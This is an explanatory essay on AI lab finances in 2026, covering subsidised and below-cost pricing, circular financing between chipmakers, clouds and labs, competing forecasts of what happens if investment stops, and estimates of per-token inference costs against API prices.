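# Would AI progress continue without investor subsidy, and how does below-cost pricing shape it?

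## Who pays for AI services today

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build large AI models and sell access to them. For most of their history, both have spent more than their customers paid, and investors, lenders and business partners have covered the difference. That money is an investment subsidy, the part of an AI company's spending that outsiders fund because sales do not cover it. Some of it reaches users as below-cost pricing, which means charging less for a service than it costs to provide. The two often go together, but a company can charge every customer more than the cost of serving them and still depend on investors, because it spends the surplus and much more on its next model.

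### What users buy

AI companies, known in the field as labs, use computing to train models and to run them. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer users. A lab pays for training before the model earns anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference adds a small cost with every answer. Researchers also need computing for experiments and, more recently, for AI agents that do research. Together with training, these uses make up R&D compute.

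Models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. Answers that take more tokens cost more to produce. Software developers usually pay by the token. Their rate is called the API price, after the application programming interface that lets one program call another, and labs normally quote it per million tokens. Most other people have either a subscription, with a flat monthly fee and a usage limit, or a free account with a tighter limit.

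Developers pay in proportion to their usage, while subscribers pay a fixed fee for usage up to a limit. If a subscriber doubles their usage within that limit, the lab's cost of serving them doubles but its revenue stays the same. Whether a subscription makes money therefore depends heavily on utilisation, the share of the limit that the subscriber uses.

### A profit on each answer and a loss on the year

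A hypothetical small lab, Quill, charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 on the inference behind them, so it has $4 left from each batch of a million. If it sells ten million batches in a year, it takes in $100 million, spends $60 million on serving, and has $40 million left. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40%.

Quill also spends $90 million on R&D compute, $55 million on staff and offices, and $30 million on servers. The servers are capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets, so accountants spread their cost over the life of the asset. If the servers last six years, $5 million counts as a cost this year. Running costs then come to $210 million against $100 million of revenue, which leaves an operating loss (running costs minus revenue) of $110 million. Quill needs more than that in cash, $135 million from outside,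 because it had to pay for the servers up front.

At the same margin, Quill would need sales of $375 million to cover its research, staff and servers, assuming those costs did not rise. Without investor funding, it would have to cut its research spending, though it could still sell answers for more than they cost to produce.

These proportions are close to Anthropic's in 2025, which the research group Epoch AI estimated using figures from the news outlet The Information. Revenue was $4.5 billion, inference cost $2.7 billion, R&D compute $4.1 billion, and staff and everything else $2.9 billion. That is a gross margin of 40% and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. The inputs were projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI describes its estimates as somewhat speculative. It had firmer numbers for two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts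 when they went public in January 2026. Both spent more on R&D compute relative to revenue than Anthropic did. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai took in $27 million and spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on R&D compute.

### Who bears the loss

Outside money enters this system at several points, and different people stand to lose it at each.

In the simplest case, investors buy shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on running costs. If the lab never earns that money back, its shareholders lose it. They include venture funds, the institutions that invest in those funds and, once the lab lists on a stock market, the public. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, compares this with the years when venture capital helped pay for cheap Uber rides. Uber eventually had to charge enough to cover its costs.

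Cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing, support labs less visibly. According to Axios, Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI below the market rate. Microsoft's shareholders bear the cost in lost income, and its size depends on whether another customer would have paid full price for the same chips. If Microsoft had spare chips, the discount would cost it very little. At the moment, another customer probably would pay full price. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

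A cloud company can also invest cash in an AI lab in return for shares. According to the economist Baker (2026) in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and Google's parent Alphabet invested $10 billion in 2026 on top of earlier money. Both have committed to buy more shares after Anthropic goes public. Amazon's and Alphabet's shareholders now bear some of Anthropic's risk, along with its other investors.

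When a lab charges a flat fee, light users help pay for heavy ones. A subscriber who reaches the usage limit every month may cost more in inference than the fee brings in. Light users' fees cover some or all of the difference, and any remaining loss falls on the lab and therefore on its investors. Some of the beneficiaries are businesses. According to Axios, the expense-tracking company Ramp found that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans, which earn OpenAI less than its enterprise plans. Axios also writes that a lab effectively loses money on every complex query. As a general claim about inference costs, that is hard to reconcile with the 40% margin the same article gives for Anthropic, unless simpler queries are very profitable.

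Paying customers cover the cost of inference for free users if they bring in enough revenue. Otherwise, investors cover it. Labs have some freedom in how they classify this cost. A lab that counts it as marketing will show a higher gross margin than one that counts it as a cost of serving users, even though the cash spent is the same.

Governments' contribution is the hardest to determine. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy organisation, argues that the US government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". Kak points to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which treats frontier AI (the most capable current models) as an existential race with China. Kak is describing something closer to an expectation of rescue than a payment, but that expectation has value because lenders may charge less if they think the state will step in. Taxpayers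 would bear the loss if a rescue came.

### One dollar's round trip

In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, the technology critic Zitron (2026) traces how a dollar connects these layers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, invests the dollar in OpenAI. OpenAI spends it on renting Nvidia chips from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or CoreWeave. The cloud provider spends it on servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, which buys the chips for those servers from Nvidia.

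Some of the dollar goes to wages, electricity and each company's profit along the way, but much of what gets back to Nvidia is available to invest again. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, so it had about 75 cents of each dollar of sales left after the direct cost of its products.

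People call such deals circular financing because the seller supplies part of the money that buyers spend on its products. Nvidia has recorded a sale and now owns part of OpenAI, but so far no member of the public has paid for anything. If OpenAI's products later bring in enough from customers, Nvidia will have made a sensible, loan-like bet on a promising buyer. Otherwise, it will in effect have swapped chips for shares worth much less than it paid.

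The loop between Anthropic and its cloud providers is shorter. Amazon and Alphabet buy Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic buys their computing. Baker accepts that a company can invest in a start-up that is also its customer, but objects to how much of the demand the sellers are funding. Baker also objects that the investments add to demand indirectly, because backing from two such large companies persuades other investors to put in money that Anthropic can then spend with Amazon and Alphabet.

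Guarantees have a similar effect, though no cash changes hands at the start. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises in Chinese what the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote about them in November 2026. Chip makers often guarantee a certain resale value for the chips a smaller company puts up as collateral, which makes it easier for that company to borrow money to buy them. The guarantor frequently takes shares in the borrower too. The Fed worries that a downturn could cost the guarantors far more than one would expect from the debts on their balance sheets.

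Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much of the market is circular. Zitron dismisses the usual reply that plenty of other customers are also buying. Cloud sales are growing fast (Chittum reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year), but those totals include the labs' own spending, so they don't show how much other customers buy. Headline figures for the deals are a poor guide as well. When Smith (2025) wrote *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* in autumn 2025, the most talked-about deal was Nvidia's agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By July 2026, the press was reporting $600 billion in financing between the two companies. In August they signed a guarantee of $105 billion, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, which tracks these deals.

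Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in its own customers at $99 billion in late July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, though this book value can include price gains as well as cash invested. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026, and Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply if a successor is less willing to finance the buyers.

### How much outside money there is

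Venture investors put $698.3 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Most of it went to AI. AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the United States, according to Dominguez's *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (2026), or about $427 billion.

A few labs dominate these totals. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took 74% of all venture money, according to Axios. Funding has since slowed. It reached a record $510 billion in the first half of the year, or about $255 billion a quarter (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the third quarter. The drop is too large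 to be explained entirely by any differences in how the two totals were counted.

The largest labs can still raise money. In early November 2026, OpenAI was raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Within a week the sum had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St. (*OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

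Large technology companies spend more on AI than venture funds do. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Columbia Business School paper, treats AI as an investment boom in physical capital: specialised hardware, electricity and purpose-built facilities. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that four companies together spent over $210 billion on such capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

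| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes $51.1 billion for its cloud division, but also covers its retail business. Adding these sums to the venture totals could count some money twice, because a dollar that a fund invests in Anthropic may later become part of Amazon's spending on data centres.

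Until recently the four companies could pay for nearly everything out of profits from search, advertising, retail and software. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Borrowing fills more of the gap. Companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to a Fed study reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The $3 trillion is separate from that borrowing and covers commitments that seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, have made without recording them as debt. These are leases that have yet to start, resale-value guarantees, and contracts that oblige the companies to pay whether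 or not they use what they ordered. The Fed cautions against comparing that total directly with debt, since much of it falls due years from now and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. High-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier loans behind the data centres, so savers and policyholders who have never knowingly invested in AI bear part of the risk.

If investors stopped subsidizing AI, models might keep improving, or progress might slow to what customers' payments could support. For now, the subsidy keeps AI cheap or free for many people, which affects who uses it and for what. Low prices may also influence which products and lines of research labs pursue.

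## The main answers to what happens if the money stops

Most people who have written about a loss of funding expect one of four outcomes: progress stalls, it slows but continues, it barely changes, or someone else starts paying for it and decides its direction. They don't always have the same event in mind. When share prices fall, investors get poorer, but a lab with cash can keep spending. A lab is in more trouble if venture funds and lenders stop providing new money, and the trouble is worse if Amazon, Google and Microsoft also cut their own budgets.

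### Progress stalls

The argument for a stall goes like this:

1. Running AI models costs more than users pay, and that won't change.
2. When investors stop covering the difference, AI companies have to raise prices.
3. Most users won't pay the higher prices, so demand falls.
4. With sales shrinking and no outside money, labs can't afford to develop new models.

The first three steps come from Zitron's *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (2025). Zitron considers generative AI unprofitable "at its core". The usual reply is that computing gets cheaper, but Zitron says the cost of running models has been rising, partly because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zitron also thinks charging by usage wouldn't help, because models need more computing to be useful for coding than people or businesses can afford. One user of the coding app Cursor spent nearly $4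 in a few minutes creating a to-do file for the model to follow.

According to Zitron, OpenAI spent 50% of its 2024 revenue on inference and another 75% on training. The inference figure alone doesn't show that OpenAI loses money serving users, but Zitron also counts other running costs and calculates that the company would have lost $2.2 billion that year even without training anything.

Zitron also asks where the labs' sales come from. Perplexity, an AI search company, spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's maker reportedly passed all of its revenue to Anthropic. Start-ups can only pay bills like these because venture funds cover their losses, so some of the labs' sales are paid for with investors' money and would disappear along with the venture funding.

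*Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) argues that the money has begun to run out. Zitron expects the boom to end when data-centre debt becomes hard to raise and AI start-ups can no longer count on venture capital. The main evidence is that OpenAI at first raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought in its autumn funding round. The company had spent $12.1 billion on serving users and on research in the first three months of the year.

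Going by Zitron's own numbers, though, OpenAI doesn't seem about to run out. It had over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and Amazon and SoftBank have sent it another $65 billion since. First-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, which is $6.4 billion less than those two costs. At that rate, the March balance alone would last almost three years. It would run out sooner if costs kept growing faster than sales, which may be happening, since Microsoft alone got about $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI from July to September.

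In August 2024, Remmelt Ellen predicted in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* that there would be a large reduction in AI investment and a matching crash in AI companies' shares within five years, both lasting at least three months. Ellen, who favours making AI companies get approval before they sell a model, has put odds on the crash and revised them six times.

| Date | Ellen's odds of a crash by August 2029 | Reason |
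|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | over 80% | Huge investment, little revenue and no profit at the major labs |
| October 2024 | over 90% | None stated |
| November 2024 | 80% | Ellen soon thought 70% would have been better |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Technology leaders had gained influence over the Trump administration faster than Ellen expected |
| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft was cancelling data-centre deals, and cheap Chinese models were competing with labs that already lost money |
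| 8 March 2025 | 60% | OpenAI had not produced a convincing GPT-5, and a recession looked possible |
| 17 March 2025 | 70% | A two-hour review of everything for and against |

The odds fell by 50 points in four months and regained 30 in five weeks, so 70% is a rough judgement. One of the reasons is also out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The March review included reasons to doubt a crash: the US government had taken a strong public stance on staying ahead in AI, the military could afford to keep the labs going, and someone might invent a model design that needs much less computing. But Ellen thought most people saw AI subscriptions as a luxury they could drop in a recession.

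The term "large reduction" is vague, and this matters more as spending grows. Ellen noticed in February 2025 that a fall from a much higher level of investment is different from a fall from the old level. If the four biggest spenders halved the $720–740 billion they expect to invest this year, they would still invest about $365 billion a year.

Ellen also bet on a crash. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Ellen pays the trader and forecaster Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and receives $25,000 if there is one. A crash requires two of three things: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million in either year, and Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion to data centres in a quarter. Ellen first estimated the chance of winning at about one in four,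 then cut it to one in eight within two weeks. Abramovitch put the chance of a crash at about 4%.

Ellen is almost certain to lose the bet. OpenAI took in more than three times its annual threshold in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's latest data-centre sales were over twelve times their threshold. But the bet was a poor test of Ellen's view. Ellen had wanted to bet on investment, and the two settled on revenue because Abramovitch worried that investment could change for unrelated reasons, such as interest rates or tariffs. Ellen thinks that in the most plausible crash, investors leave and most subscribers stay. This contradicts the third step of the argument for a stall, in which customers leave too.

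#### A crash that starts in the laboratory

Zitron and Ellen expect financial trouble to come first and then hurt research, but the order could be reversed. In January 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that progress might "hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that nobody foresees or quickly solves (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). Many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace, so a wall could cause a financial crash. Bengio considers this unlikely and expects progress to continue. If progress did hit a wall, research would have stalled before investors pulled out, and more money might not restart it.

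David Bader, a data scientist whom Milmo also interviewed, thinks today's methods may be the cause of the wall. Bader says that if human-level AI needs a fundamentally different approach, making current models bigger is like trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. Similar warnings have been wrong before. In August 2024 the AI researcher Igor Krawczuk, whom Ellen quotes, was 80% certain that current techniques couldn't produce efficient reasoning and planning, and doubted that investment would last if the labs failed to deliver them within months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model the next month, and investment has grown enormously since.

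David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, thinks investors have set themselves a very hard target. In October 2025 he argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investment that companies were proposing for the next decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of work, including most office jobs. People were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. Cahn thought that new models were improving less than before and that leading researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI.

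A reader replied to Cahn that AI could produce large gains without AGI. The world produces about $110 trillion a year and pays about $55 trillion of that in wages, so if AI raised output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%, the gain would be well over $3 trillion a year. That's a good reason to think useful AI could be worth the money to the world. But investors need AI companies to collect enough of the gain as revenue, and competition might leave most of it with their customers.

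Cahn suspects that the boom could delay AGI over the next ten to twenty years. High salaries draw students out of doctoral programmes, companies reward work that produces results within one to three years, and most of the money goes into one approach. If Cahn is right, a smaller boom would delay the next few models but might help research in the long run.

### Progress slows but continues

People who expect a slowdown argue that a typical AI answer already sells for more than it costs to compute. Independent hosting companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at prices far below the leading labs', and they have no obvious reason to sell at a loss. If a slightly weaker model is profitable at those prices, the labs' models are probably profitable at their higher prices, unless they cost much more to run.

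If selling answers does make money, nobody has a reason to switch the models off when funding stops. The labs have already paid to train them, and the chips are already in the data centres. If a lab went bankrupt, another company could buy its models and run them at a profit.

A lab that stops training new models soon loses its customers if its rivals release better ones, but it can keep them if its rivals have stopped too. Suppose that Quill, the small lab from the earlier example, can't afford its next model. If its rival Nib can, Quill's customers move to Nib and Quill fails. If Nib can't either, Quill's model remains one of the best available and customers keep paying for it. Both labs can then save up and release improved models less often, which gives each model longer to earn back its cost.

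On this view, most of the losses come from growth. A lab with a 50% gross margin can use half its computing to serve customers and half for research, and its sales will cover the computing bill for both. It needs outside money if it wants three times as much computing next year, because it then has to do research on the scale of next year's sales while earning only this year's income. Without investors, it would grow only as fast as its sales allowed.

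The argument depends on funding stopping for everyone at once. If Google kept training models with profits from search, or the Chinese government paid for a national project, every lab without such a backer would be in Quill's original position. When the best models stop improving, free open-weight models also have time to catch up, and the labs could lose the margin that was supposed to pay for research. Even a positive margin may not be enough. Quill's didn't cover its staff and offices, so it would have to shrink before it had anything to spend on research.

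*Understanding the AI Bubble*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also distinguishes inference from training. It says that computing for inference still needs significant investment and that AI applications get too little. It expresses cautious optimism about computing for training but says that part could be a bubble. If so, investors could lose a lot of money on training while demand for existing models kept rising.

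It is harder to say how much slower progress would be. One of the writer Todd's readers argued that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because progress comes from exponential growth in computing and from better methods, and both depend on more money and more people entering the field each year. A crash would interrupt that growth. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held over $250 billion that it had no good way to invest, so a shortage of funds would hardly have held it back. A contributor to the forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped* similarly argues that even if AGI were technically close, a lab with no investors might not be able to afford the last few models needed to reach it.

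*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a more reassuring estimate. On an optimistic projection, labs would train models by 2031 with 200 to 400 times as much computing as the models in service when the paper was written. If the investment bubble burst, that might fall to a third, or roughly 70 to 130 times as much, so the computing used for training would still grow, but more slowly.

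### A funding shock changes little

There are two separate reasons to think a shock would barely matter. One is that the richest companies would keep paying. The other is that AI will soon do the research itself and earn enough to pay for it.

The first reason, given in Todd's reply to the reader, is that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the large cloud companies have steady income from businesses that don't rise and fall with the economy. Past investment has also already secured a lot of growth in computing power. According to Sequoia Capital, an average AI data centre takes about two years to build, so if companies cut their budgets today, computing power might keep growing for a year or two. Todd suggests that new advances could have attracted new money by then. The point about delay persuaded the reader, who had feared that lower investment would lead to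 weaker models, which would reduce investment further.

Todd also admits that the argument has weakened. Debt now pays for more of the building, and capital expenditure is much higher relative to the big companies' revenue. Milmo reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres up to 2028 and expected the companies' cash flow to cover only half of it. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, changed his mind for much the same reason. In 2024 he thought that Google, Microsoft or Meta could lose an expensive bet on AI without endangering the wider system. In January 2026 he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that investment had grown beyond what such companies could bear.

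Some of the big companies' income also comes from the labs they are supposed to be able to rescue. Zitron (2026) estimates in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's $34 billion in AI revenue in its last financial year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed contracts to spend over $1 trillion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If the labs couldn't pay, the cloud companies would lose that income just when the labs needed more help. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, which provided only about 7% of its total revenue in that financial year. But the share had risen to about 11% by the latest quarter, and Microsoft would have less reason to build data centres for a customer that couldn't pay.

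The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more relaxed about a crash. *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, from autumn 2025, gives about a 25% chance that at some point in the next few years the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index will fall 20% and stay down for six months. If AI shares did fall, Mowshowitz would probably buy more. Mowshowitz thinks such a fall would usually have little lasting effect and would "presumably slow down progress slightly". The exception is a case like Bengio's, in which prices fall because AI's prospects really have worsened.

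Mowshowitz doesn't expect a repeat of the dot-com crash of 2000, for several reasons. The leading AI companies have real and fast-growing sales, and labs were short of computing power at the time, with even older chips getting more expensive to rent. Even a well-priced market in AI shares would be risky, because prices include some chance of enormous success and would fall if that chance shrank. A 20% drop is also fairly ordinary, since the wider market has had about five in fifty years.

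This is a forecast about share prices, and a 20% fall is much milder than the end of outside funding. One reader objected that labs need huge sums for data centres and staff, and that frightened investors might not fund even projects that made economic sense. Another answered that the US or Chinese government could pay instead. Mowshowitz's case also relies on fast growth. Labs needed revenue to rise by 100–200% a year, and in 2025 they were exceeding that. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. At that rate, it would grow by about 90% in a year, slightly below the range labs needed.

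#### If AI does the research

The second reason for thinking that a shock would matter little depends on AI improving very soon. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

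The group had been moving its forecasts earlier all year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier forecasts. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

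The jump in November came mainly from estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their August model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They then tried several ways of projecting what comes next.

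| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each step up in model ability | July or December 2027 |
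| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep improving itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The results are close together, but several of the methods share inputs, so they are weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be. METR's estimate is also uncertain: METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

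If the forecast is right, labs may need funding for only another year or so. After that, AI could replace the most expensive researchers and might do enough paid work to cover its own costs. But none of these projections tests what happens if the money stops first, and AI systems doing research would still need computing power for their experiments. Two of the same authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected slower growth in training compute and staff numbers to slow progress, before counting any help from AI. By their account, a funding collapse in early 2027 would do much more damage than one in 2028.

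### Money continues but changes hands

The last answer is that losing investors' money would change what labs build more than how fast AI improves. On this view, AI is useful enough that somebody will keep paying for it, so the technology will survive, but labs will build what the new payers want. If the money comes from advertisers and mass-market users, labs will put more of their effort into products that hold people's attention.

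The technology analyst Benedict Evans supplies the first part of this argument. He told Milmo that you don't have to believe in AGI to think generative AI is important, and that it will change how "advertising, search, software and social networks" work. He also doesn't think the spending is outrageous, because the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year on extraction. Google and Meta already make most of their money from advertising, so AI that improved their ads could pay for itself even if nobody bought a chatbot subscription.

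Cahn saw some companies moving in a similar direction in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon seemed to think current models were good enough to make money from, and were concentrating on getting people to use them. Labs and companies such as Oracle and Meta were still investing on a scale that only a bet on AGI could explain. Cahn's argument implies that if investors lost faith in AGI, more of the industry would have to follow Microsoft and Amazon.

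Ellen expects a crash but describes how labs might avoid one. Unless investment stops soon, labs could carry on for some years and find ways to keep their customers, for example with chatbots that are hard to leave because they adapt to each person. They could then sell personalised ads. OpenAI has already begun putting ads in ChatGPT.

Governments could also fund AI labs. Ellen guesses that the Pentagon already treats OpenAI and Anthropic as strategic assets it would want to control and might prop up. A lab that depended on military contracts would have a strong reason to work on surveillance data, drones and other things that armies buy, and little reason to chase attention.

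Many people in the industry expect businesses to decide instead. *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) reports that the more than 300 founders and investors at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco in November 2025 mostly wanted to talk about agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks for a user, and that AGI had faded from the conversation. They have agents to sell, so their enthusiasm doesn't prove that customers will buy. But business money may pull research in a different direction from advertising money. An advertiser pays for the time people spend with a product, so a lab profits if that time is cheap to provide. A business pays to get work done and may accept a large bill for a model that can finish a difficult job, which gives a lab more reason to keep making its models more capable.

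### What the disagreement turns on

These positions make different assumptions about matters of fact:

- **The cost of serving users.** Zitron's argument fails at the first step if answers sell for more than they cost. The argument for a slowdown fails if they don't.
- **Whether sales can pay for research.** A lab can make money on every answer and still have nothing left for its next model.
- **Prices and demand.** If labs had to charge the full cost, a stall would require many customers to leave. Ellen expects most subscribers to stay.
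- **How much progress depends on growing computing budgets.** A funding shock does little harm if better methods, or AI researchers, can make up for slower growth in computing.
- **What a collapse would leave behind.** Models, chips and data centres would outlast their owners, but someone would still have to pay for electricity, repairs and skilled staff.
- **What cheap and free access does to research.** Hundreds of millions of users who pay little or nothing may pull labs towards different work from a few large customers who pay a lot.
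- **Whether advertising changes what labs build.** Ads could simply pay for free accounts, or they could give labs a reason to train models that keep people talking.

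## Whether AI services are sold below cost

Labs probably sell tokens to developers for well over the cost of inference. Subscriptions lose money on heavy users but may still make money overall. Free accounts bring in little or nothing, but at OpenAI in 2025 paying customers brought in enough to cover them. These comparisons count only the cost of inference and exclude research, staff and marketing.

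### What a token costs to produce

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Most large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the number of these active parameters determines how much arithmetic the token takes. Each active parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs about two trillion operations per token.

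A trillion active parameters is a reasonable guess for the largest models of spring 2026. A lab that trains for three months on 300 megawatts of chips gets about 10²⁷ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token of training text, and one estimate of the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 10²⁷ operations can train a model with slightly over a trillion active parameters.

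The rest of the estimate is about chips. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity runs about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and costs about $15 billion a year. Each chip can do up to 10 quadrillion operations a second if the model stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers. Suppose it manages 60% of that:

- $15 billion ÷ 400,000 chips ÷ 8,760 hours = about $4.30 per chip per hour
- 6 quadrillion operations per second ÷ 2 trillion per token = 3,000 tokens per second, or 10.8 million per hour
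- $4.30 ÷ 10.8 = about $0.40 per million tokens

With 8-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chip runs half as fast and the cost doubles to $0.80.

This is the cost of input, the text a model reads. Output costs more because a model writes one token at a time. Before each new token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so labs process many requests in a batch and fetch the parameters once for all of them. But every conversation needs its own stored data, and when the memory is full the batch can't grow.

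A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of memory. If half of it holds conversations averaging 300,000 tokens, and each token takes up 9 kilobytes, the rack can process a batch of about 2,500 requests at once, which is roughly enough to keep the chips busy. A very large model probably needs 15–22 kilobytes per token even with excellent compression, so only 1,100–1,600 requests would fit. With worse compression, even fewer would. If batches are two to five times too small, and generating output is about three times less efficient than reading input for other reasons, output costs 6–15 times as much per token as input.

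Output tokens cost more in longer conversations. A conversation of a million tokens takes up over three times as much memory as one of 300,000, so fewer than a third as many fit in the same memory and each output token costs over three times as much. The table compares these costs with Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, taken from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

| Per million tokens | Estimated cost, 4-bit | Estimated cost, 8-bit | Price of Opus 5.5 |
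|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.40 | $0.80 | $4 |
| Output, 300,000-token conversation | $2.40–6 | $4.80–12 | $20 |
| Output, million-token conversation | $8–20 | $16–40 | $20 |

If Opus 5.5 is about this size, Anthropic's margin on input tokens sold at full price is 80–90%. That margin matters more than the margin on output, because most of the tokens developers pay for are input. Only very long conversations look likely to lose money.

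The estimate could be far off. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many active parameters Opus 5.5 has, and the cost of processing input rises in proportion to that number. Rented chips also cost money while idle, so a lab whose chips sit unused half the time pays twice as much per token. Many customers also pay less than full price. Sacra mentions lower rates for input that a developer sends repeatedly and for work that can wait, though repeated input is also cheaper to process.

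Chip rental prices vary too. Anthropic pays significantly more for computing under short-term deals than under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on the short-term deals at $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half its total spending on computing and infrastructure. But even if chips cost twice as much as in the estimate, input would cost $0.80–1.60 per million tokens to process, against a price of $4.

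### What independent hosts charge

The argument that labs profit on each answer usually starts by comparing their prices with those of independent hosts. In spring 2026, hosts typically charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that performed slightly worse on benchmarks than the best American ones. The leading labs charged $2–5 and $12–25 for their best models, which suggests that they had a large profit margin on each answer.

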